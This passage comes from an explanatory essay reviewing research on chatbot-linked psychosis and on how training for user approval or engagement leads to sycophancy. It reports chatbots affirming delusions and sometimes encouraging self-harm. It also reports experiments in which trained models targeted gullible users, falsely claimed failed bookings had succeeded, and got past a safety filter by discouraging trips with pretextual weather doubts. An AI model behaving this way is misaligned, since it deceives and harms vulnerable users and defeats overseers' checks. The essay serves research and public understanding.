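If Alexander's rates applied to 800 million users, there would be between 8,000 and 80,000 cases a year. OpenAI's figure was 560,000 people in a single week. The two do not conflict, because OpenAI counted anyone who seemed psychotic or manic, while Alexander's respondents counted people whose condition they connected with a chatbot. Most of the people in OpenAI's count may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

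Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT." Three raters then read the clinicians' notes on patients with psychosis. They classified 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also reports 17 patients with psychosis who used AI with no apparent effect either way.

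The raters sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 64% it was an "amplifier" that worsened existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the object of the delusion. That leaves at most four patients whose illness it might have set off. But 61% of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks that people in the early stages are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age could also explain the difference, since a first episode usually comes in youth and young people use chatbots more.

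A Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, did a similar study. It searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms*. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients had probably come to some harm, including worse delusions, suicidal thoughts, mania and eating disorders. Eleven had worse delusions, or about 2 in 10,000 of all the patients, not far from Vanderbilt's 1.3 in 10,000.

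A case could appear in either study only if a clinician had learned of the patient's chatbot use and recorded it. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that he was seeing "the tip of the iceberg," though he also thought that part of the rise in notes mentioning chatbots came from staff paying more attention. He said the study did not show that chatbots had caused the harm. Both studies covered only people already in psychiatric care, which is a larger limitation for anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill.

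### What users and their chat logs report

Morrin and colleagues studied people who might never have seen a psychiatrist. They analyzed 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users submitted 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners and friends submitted the other 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and in 50 of the 102 the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 accounts, more than half mentioned isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship and four described a suicide.

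More than half of the people reporting on themselves already had a psychiatric diagnosis. The form for relatives did not ask about this, so the overall figure of 32% is probably too low. Some of the reported episodes might have happened anyway. Nobody checked the accounts, and people who had used a chatbot through a bad period without harm had no reason to contact the group. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

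Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through the same support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had an AI model label each message with codes such as "endorses delusion" and compared a sample of its labels with their own. The labels matched 78% of the time.

The chatbots showed some sign of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages, but one of the six signs was summarizing what the user had said, which good listeners also do. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are harder to explain away, as are the 21% in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations with romantic messages went on more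 than twice as long afterward, though a person falling in love with a chatbot would presumably keep talking to it anyway.

Replies to users in crisis were much less consistent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged them, a sixth and a third. This matters for the precursor reading because misalignment means a *reliable* tendency, and in these logs the chatbot reliably flattered users but did not reliably encourage self-harm. The encouragement may be an occasional result of flattery when the user is suicidal, or it may be a separate failure of the safety training.

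The study has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no evidence of delusions and did not examine conversations with ordinary users, who may receive just as much flattery and come to no harm. The logs therefore show that chatbots affirmed delusions at great length, but not how the users would have fared with a more skeptical chatbot or with none.

### How a conversation can spiral

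*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains the process as a feedback loop between a person who likes to be agreed with and a chatbot that tends to agree. The title refers to a rare psychiatric condition in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone they live with, usually someone who has little contact with other people.

A spiral might begin when a user who has been reading about physics wonders whether he has noticed something the experts missed. The chatbot tells him the idea is promising and extends it, perhaps with some equations. Its answers are fluent and confident on every subject, so he can't easily tell praise from assessment. People tend to prefer evidence for what they already think, so he comes back more certain and states the idea as a discovery.

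The chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, which now contains a lot of text that treats the discovery as real, so a skeptical reply would not fit. Dohnány and colleagues tested this part of the loop by having two copies of an OpenAI model talk to each other, with one playing a paranoid user, and found that paranoia in either copy increased paranoia in the other. If the product has memory, the chatbot can carry his theory and the name he has given it into a new conversation. Meanwhile, he may be sleeping less and seeing fewer people who would tell him that he is wrong. Alexander suggests that in someone prone to mania, the excitement and lost sleep could trigger a full episode, which would make the beliefs even stranger.

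According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians describe users drifting toward delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. Replies can therefore look harmless to anyone who checks them one at a time.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects to the comparison with *folie à deux* because one of the two people in the classic condition is psychotic, and a chatbot is not. The objection seems right about the name, but the feedback loop between user and chatbot does not depend on the chatbot being psychotic. Dohnány and colleagues say they are not claiming that a chatbot has beliefs, only that it can play the part of someone who does.

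### Why a careful reasoner could go wrong too

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether only gullible people could be caught in such a loop. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who changes her confidence after each piece of evidence by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes.

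The user in the model wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. The claim is true, but she starts out 50% confident in it. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing between the two sides in proportion to her confidence in each. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever evidence will best support the opinion she has just voiced, making it up if necessary. The model's main setting, π, is the fraction of replies that are sycophantic.

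The user at first assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies the odds she gives to the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. One misleading reply takes her from 50% to 60% confidence in the false view, and three take her to 77%. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" when she reaches 99% confidence in the false view, which takes 12 more misleading replies than truthful ones. An impartial chatbot has less than a 1% chance of causing this, because its replies favor the truth 60% of the time whatever she says.

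When the chatbot is fully sycophantic (π = 1), the more a simulated user leans toward a false view, the more often she voices it and the more often the chatbot gives her evidence for it. She ended up 99% sure of the falsehood in about half of 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds each. Even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, spirals into false belief were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

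Stopping the chatbot from making things up helps, but it can still flatter by choosing among true facts. When the user voices the false view, the chatbot can support it if at least one of its two facts points that way, which has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²). A fact chosen at random would support the false view only 40% of the time. If the chatbot flatters in every reply, then once the user is more than about 71% confident in the falsehood, the next true fact she hears is more likely than not to strengthen her belief in it.

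Another remedy is to warn the user. In a second version of the model, she knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to work out how often it does. She does far better, but spirals are still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of the replies are sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery becomes obvious and she stops trusting the chatbot. For a warned user, the chatbot that tells only the truth is more dangerous than the one that invents things, probably because its flattery is harder to detect.

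The model proves less than the paper's title suggests. The first simulated user reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, so she is not an ideal reasoner in the everyday sense. She also has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and a single outside source that ignored her opinions could correct her beliefs. Chandra and colleagues chose the model's settings for plausibility and tested no human subjects. They do show that a spiral can occur even when the user is rational and the chatbot is not trying to deceive her. The simulated chatbot aims only to support whatever she said last, and the delusion is a side effect. This is roughly how harm would arise from a proxy on the precursor reading, although the chatbot in the model does not plan anything or resist correction.

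### A randomized trial

The best way to separate cause from coincidence is to assign people to different conditions at random, as Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

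People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

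The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people using voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text. Those assigned personal subjects finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, but were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned condition affected. Six minutes a day was about average with the expressive voice but unusually long with text, so the adjustment compares typical users of the expressive voice with heavy users of text.

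Every group in the trial used a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, and Fang and colleagues note that the season or the holidays might explain the drop. The trial was also far too small, and its participants' chatbot use was far too light, to provide evidence about delusions. At Alexander's looser rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of seeing even one case among 981 people in four weeks is less than 1 in 100. The average participant talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, while some of the people in Moore's logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

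### Evidence of benefit

If users' own accounts count as evidence of harm, they should count as evidence of benefit too. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which users said that chatbots had made them happier, offered insights without judging them, and reduced their suicidal thoughts. Some of the Danish patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less alone.

Moore and colleagues also describe a randomized trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot designed for therapy. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Because the waiting-list group received no treatment, the trial does not show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. The lawsuits also concern products that, unlike this one, were not built for treatment. Østergaard says he is not impressed by the trials so far.

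Chatbots might therefore prevent more suicides than they contribute to, or fewer. An overall benefit would weaken the case for keeping distressed people away from them altogether. It would matter less to the precursor reading, because a chatbot could act against some users' interests while helping most of those who confide in it.

### What is known about cause

The best-supported claim is that chatbots can make an existing or emerging delusion worse. Clinicians in two countries reached that judgment about particular patients, chatbots affirm delusions in the logs, and there is a plausible explanation of how this would do harm. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, a clinician named Sakata compares chatbot use with drinking and poor sleep, which can aggravate psychosis in people who are prone to it. A case report, *Substance-induced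 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, similarly describes the chatbot as one of several things that made a patient's illness worse, but not as the main cause.

It is much less clear that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Alexander's six cases and the handful at Vanderbilt are consistent with this, but a first episode often comes without obvious warning, and a person may start talking to a chatbot all night because the illness has already begun.

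The evidence on suicide is even weaker, although suicide is central to the lawsuits. None of these studies compared suicide rates between people who used chatbots and people who didn't. In the logs, a chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm. That is damning whether or not it changed what anyone did, but we can't tell from the logs how often it did.

Some researchers think the timing of the cases hints that chatbots cause these harms. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The harms reported to the Human Line Project mostly began between April and September 2025, just after OpenAI released its unusually sycophantic update and let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. But more than half of the Vanderbilt study period came after May 2024, and chatbot use was growing fast throughout. The Human Line Project opened its form in August 2025, and people whose troubles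 had just begun were probably the most likely to fill it in.

OpenAI could test whether its chatbot causes these harms much better than outsiders can, because its A/B tests are already randomized experiments. With a million people in each group, its detector would flag about 700 in each for possible psychosis or mania in a typical week. If it flagged 840 in a group using a more sycophantic version, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The detector's false alarms would also matter less, because they would affect both groups.

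## How could training on user approval harm a vulnerable minority?

Theory and simulations suggest that training on user approval can lead a chatbot to feed some users' delusions, even though no AI company wants this and most users never see it happen. It is harder to say whether this training has had that effect in real products, partly because nobody knows how many people would reward a reply that harms them.

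### Why a high rating can hide a bad reply

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Goodhart's law* is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The call center whose staff got rid of difficult callers is one example.

The simplest explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that a user's rating of a reply has two parts:

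rating = true value + error

A reply's rating is its true value plus an error, which is positive when the user likes the reply more than it deserves. A developer who trains on ratings favors highly rated replies, whether value or error made the rating high. If value and error are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, a reply rated 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average, and error accounts for the rest. In general, the share that comes from true value is its variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has four times the variance of the value, that share is a fifth, and the same reply is on average only 0.6 points better. Selecting more strongly for ratings therefore increases the average error as well as the average value.

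*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and points out that this kind of error is wasteful but not harmful, because true value still rises with the rating, only more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. It proves that which form applies depends on how common extreme errors are.

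A vulnerable user's rating can contain an extreme error. Someone in a manic episode may be delighted to be told he is a prophet and give his highest rating to the reply that does him the most harm. His error also depends on the reply's true value, because he likes the reply for the same reason it is bad for him.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can fail. In *regressional* failure, selecting for the measure selects for noise along with value, as when a team chooses basketball players by height alone (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). In *extremal* failure, the measure tracked the goal over the range that people had observed, but optimization pushes beyond that range. Warm replies are often good in ordinary conversation, but that is weak evidence that they are good from a model trained to be far warmer than any normal person.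 In *causal* failure, someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, as a teacher might by changing students' grades. Similarly, a model could earn users' gratitude with compliments instead of good advice.

*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The catastrophe argument is mostly about this kind of failure, in which a capable system works out how people score it and influences them. But training can also produce behavior that looks adversarial in a model that hasn't worked this out, by rewarding whatever happened to influence the rater.

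### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a language model can be optimized against a proxy before its replies get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labeled 100,000 comparisons between replies with the gold model and used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n* sampling (generating n replies and keeping the one the proxy scores highest). They also scored the results with the gold model.

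The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it for a while, leveled off, and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original model, whose score counts as zero. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, and further optimization makes the replies worse than the original model's. The curve for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), which bends down more gradually. In either case, a developer who watched only the proxy score would see no sign of the peak.

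Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy models and more data reduced the problem. Making the language model larger did not make it worse, which is mildly reassuring, although they compared only two sizes.

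The gold model's scores counted as correct by definition, so the experiment measured only the gap between a proxy and people's ratings. It did not measure how far people's ratings depart from what is good for them, as when the manic user rewards a harmful reply. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the study's main limitation. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of adversarial strategies, which theirs were not.

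### When an incomplete goal is bound to backfire

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when this sort of decline is inevitable. In their mathematical model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only the first two into the goal because the others are harder to measure.

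The four attributes compete for limited attention and screen space. In the example, this limit means that the squares of their values can add up to no more than 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5. A system that maximizes the sum of revenue and quality will raise each of those to about 7.1 and let diversity and well-being fall to zero. That sum rises from 10 to about 14, while the total for all four attributes falls from 20 to about 14.

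Their main theorem is much stronger than the example. For any outcome, however bad, the robot will eventually produce a worse one if something its goal omits can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the goal includes. The theorem assumes that the person always wants more of every attribute, and that a large enough gain in one must reduce another. It also assumes that this trade eventually does the person more harm than good. This happens if, as each attribute increases, it is worth less and less relative to what must be given up for it. Finally, the theorem assumes that the goal never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit.

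The error in the goal need not be large, either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a small reward for a useful step toward its real goal, a twentieth of the reward for the goal. An agent that maximizes its average reward stays at that step indefinitely, because reaching the goal would mean a very long wait before it could earn anything more. Keeping people in conversation is a step of this kind for a chatbot that is supposed to help them.

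In practice, companies revise the goals they optimize. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who revises the goal often enough can keep making things better, as long as the robot does not waste resources and the designer can see the effects on the things that matter. OpenAI made such a revision when it withdrew the sycophantic update of April 2025. It could act within days because the flattery was obvious to ordinary users. If the harm had been confined to a small group, the company might not have noticed any need for a revision.

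The theorem also can't settle the argument about catastrophe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) notes that the paper presenting the theorem, like several others on Goodhart's law, does not address which models would be informative about risks on that scale.

### An invented example with 2% of users

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of a chatbot's users are *gameable*, meaning that they give high ratings to a harmful reply. An ordinary reply scores 0.6 with everyone. A harmful reply that validates whatever the user has said scores 0.9 with gameable users and 0.2 with everyone else. The true value of the ordinary reply is also 0.6, but that of the harmful reply is −10.

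| What the chatbot does | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the ordinary reply | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 0.214 | −10.000 |
| Gives only gameable users the harmful reply | 0.606 | 0.388 |

Validating everyone scores badly (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.214), so training on these scores would eliminate that behavior. But validating only the gameable users scores slightly better than treating everyone properly (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606), so training would favor this selective validation even though average true value falls by more than a third.

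A company that tracked average satisfaction would barely notice the change, and any difference it did notice would look like an improvement. If the scores were thumbs-up rates, the company would need about 53,000 ratings of each version to distinguish a difference of 0.006 clearly from chance.

The harmful policy scores higher only if the model can tell who is gameable. With these scores, the harmful reply has the higher expected score when the user is more than 57% likely to be gameable. Since only 2% of users are, the model would need a cue about 65 times as common among gameable users as among others. One remark is unlikely to provide that, but the model can combine cues from many remarks in a long conversation, and from earlier conversations if the product has memory. At a threshold of 57%, some users who received the harmful reply would not be gameable.

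### The experiment by Williams and Carroll

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce a policy like this. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need a rater to compare two replies.

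Other language models played the users, and another wrote their starting situations. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing, and likes encouragement | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
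| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and will give higher ratings after a good experience with it | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

When every user was gameable, the harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. This surprised the researchers because the method cannot search for new strategies. It can only reinforce replies the model already produces, and the model's safety training had discouraged many of the highest-rated replies.

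Not everyone in distress would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward it. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages. The model could also learn to target gameable users from other differences between the descriptions, without being told that they were gullible.

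In one demonstration, a model received two almost identical messages from users whose described character differed, and only the gameable user got the harmful reply. A model could therefore misbehave reliably with a few people and still look unreliable on average. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10% of the cases in which users raised it. We cannot tell from these logs whether the chatbots misbehaved unreliably or did so reliably with certain users, because every user had already reported harm and the researchers did not vary who was asking.

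### Distorted reasoning

Williams and colleagues also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and let it write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before it replied, which it had not done during training. They gave it the same user twice, once with gameable traits and once without.

In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when the researchers made that as hard as possible to argue. Sometimes it misread the situation to reach the conclusion training rewarded. It was often openly willing to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, and in rare cases it gave a harmful motive with no such excuse. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, who are good at finding justifications for what they already want to do.

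Williams and colleagues stop short of concluding that the model intended to manipulate people, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The result is especially worrying for anyone who hopes to catch misalignment by reading a model's reasoning, because a reviewer who read the scratchpad would often have found apparent concern for the user next to advice that would hurt them.

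### Fixes that sometimes made things worse

The researchers tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version worked well everywhere.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, and the filter did not catch this. A user would eventually discover that a ticket did not exist, but might never suspect that the weather was not the real reason for the advice.

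Standard tests did not catch the problem either. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety examples to the training improved some scores but did not remove the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, so a company relying on these tests could have released a harmful model.

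Judging the model's replies directly worked better when the harm was blatant, as in the therapy and political settings. But only the developer can do this properly, because it requires examples of the kind of conversation the model trained on.

### Simulated users and small models

The obvious objection is that the experiment's users were all simulated. The researchers decided which users would reward harm and wrote the instructions for the models that played them, so they in effect built in the weakness that the trained model exploited. They concede that the feedback in the action-advice setting is unrealistic. Real ratings are presumably also sparser and less consistent than those of a language model following instructions, which would make it harder for a model to learn to identify a small group.

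Williams and colleagues reply that their result needs only a small fraction of real users to behave like the gameable ones. This is a reasonable defense of the mechanism, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect would be. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers were correct. They argue that users should be easier to exploit than paid evaluators, because users tell a model about themselves, while it usually has no information about the evaluator who will score it. That seems right, though misleading someone about a programming question is very different from encouraging a drug habit.

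The size of the model is a weaker objection, because the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the Llama model. All of these are still small compared with the models behind today's leading chatbots. A more capable model might be better at spotting a gameable user, but it would probably also have had much better safety training, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

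Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with real users or a leading model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a related study, found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could put false information into a model's answers to everyone. This supports the idea that a few people's ratings can noticeably change a model. But those people were trying to corrupt the model, unlike a lonely person clicking thumbs up.

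The experiment also used exchanges of only one or two rounds. The researchers tried training over as many as ten rounds, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Because the spirals described in the lawsuits took weeks or months, the experiment does not show that training on approval would teach a model to cause one on purpose. But it does suggest how a model could learn to give replies that contribute to one.

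### Do people prefer flattery?

The experiment assumes that some people reward bad replies. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of them that they were not.

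They then ran two randomized experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

People who got the flattering version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They nevertheless rated its replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Many of them probably did not realize they were being flattered, because they described it as objective and fair about as often as the other group described the critical version that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues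 (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative in the live experiment was a chatbot told to find the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Few people would enjoy that, and an honest adviser wouldn't do it. A fairer test would have compared the flattering chatbot with one that wasn't told to take either side. Even so, people rated the harsh version only slightly lower, which suggests that many of them will tolerate criticism.

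The study used fairly minor conflicts by design, so it does not show that anyone rewards a chatbot for encouraging self-harm. It also found no small group of people whose approval was unusually easy to game. The preference for flattery was modest and held across differences in personality, age and attitude toward AI.

That finding suggests a simpler way for training to harm vulnerable users, in which the model never has to identify them. In a modified version of the invented example, everyone rates a flattering reply at 0.65 and an ordinary one at 0.6. Flattery has the same true value as an ordinary reply, 0.6, for 98% of people, but a true value of −10 for the other 2%. Flattering everyone raises the model's average score from 0.6 to 0.65 and lowers the average true value to 0.388, the same as when the model singled out gameable users. The gain in score is more than eight times as large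 as in that case, and the model needs no cues, so it should learn this policy much more easily.

The sycophantic ChatGPT update looks more like this kind of failure, because it flattered people in general. A company is more likely to catch such flattery, since any user can notice it. But the average rating would give the company even more reason to keep it.

### What users of Claude reward

Anthropic has studied the ratings people give in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users, which they define as distorting a user's view of reality, replacing the user's moral judgment, or taking over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

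Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was rare, appearing in 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It usually arose because Claude validated what the user already believed, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED," rather than because Claude made something up. Users often asked for this validation and built on it, and in most of the patterns the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

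The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This was true for distorted beliefs, moral judgments and actions, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

Among conversations that showed signs of actual harm, the thumbs-up rate was well below average when users expressed regret after acting on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written for them. The rate was above average when users had adopted a false belief. We would expect this pattern if people give lower ratings for harm they recognize. Someone who regrets a message to an ex-partner knows that something went wrong, but someone who now believes in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot helped uncover it. User ratings may therefore be least trustworthy for delusions,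 where the families suing OpenAI allege some of the worst harm.

These data are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone who spent an evening discussing their theory might have clicked thumbs up because the conversation was long and absorbing, regardless of what Claude said about the theory. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

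Sharma and colleagues also tested a signal closer to the ones that companies use in training. They used a *preference model*, a reward model that predicts which reply people would prefer, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose from more and more of those replies. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen did not change substantially.

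This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which training on human preferences steadily pushes a model toward harmful validation. The preference model did not reproduce the bias in users' raw ratings. But it did not correct for that bias either, so training on it would have put little pressure on a model that already gave disempowering replies to change. Choosing the best of 32 is also fairly mild optimization. Gao and colleagues went up to the best of 60,000, and the damage in their experiments came after a period of apparent improvement.

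## Were the deployed chatbots trained for engagement?

One company, Chai Research, has published a paper on how it used engagement to decide what its chatbots said. OpenAI has acknowledged training ChatGPT partly on user approval, and it reportedly released one version partly because people came back to it more often. Public debate tends not to distinguish between these practices, but a company can make a chatbot hold people's attention in at least four ways.

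| Route | What the company does | Where the evidence is clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Training on engagement | Rewards replies that keep people talking or bring them back | Chai, in a paper by its own researchers |
| Training on user approval | Rewards replies that people rate highly | OpenAI, in its own account |
| Choosing between finished versions | Builds several versions and releases one that people use more | OpenAI, in newspaper reporting |
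| Product features | Adds memory, follow-up questions or humanlike characters | Many companies, since anyone can see the features, but the motives are in dispute |

These differences affect what we can infer from a harmful reply. A model trained on a score can pick up habits that nobody at the company chose or even noticed, whereas a memory feature exists because somebody decided to add it. Choosing between finished versions falls in between, because the company knows which version people use more but may not know why.

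### What Chai did

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Chai and Character.AI are separate companies, so Chai's methods are not evidence of how Character.AI trained its models.

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) took GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. Paying people to rate its replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. They used millions of these examples to train a second, much smaller model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot then drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one that the smaller model scored highest.

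This method is best-of-n sampling, with n set to four. Chai trained the scorer on engagement but left the chatbot unchanged, so even the clearest published case is not quite a chatbot trained for engagement. The difference matters little to users because they still receive the replies most likely to keep them talking. Irvine and colleagues described the method as a first step toward reinforcement learning, which would train the chatbot itself to produce such replies. They planned to keep retraining both the scorer and the chatbot on the latest conversations.

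Chai tested the method by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without a scorer. A 30-day test on new users compared three scorers. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third predicted both.

| What the scorer predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
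|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
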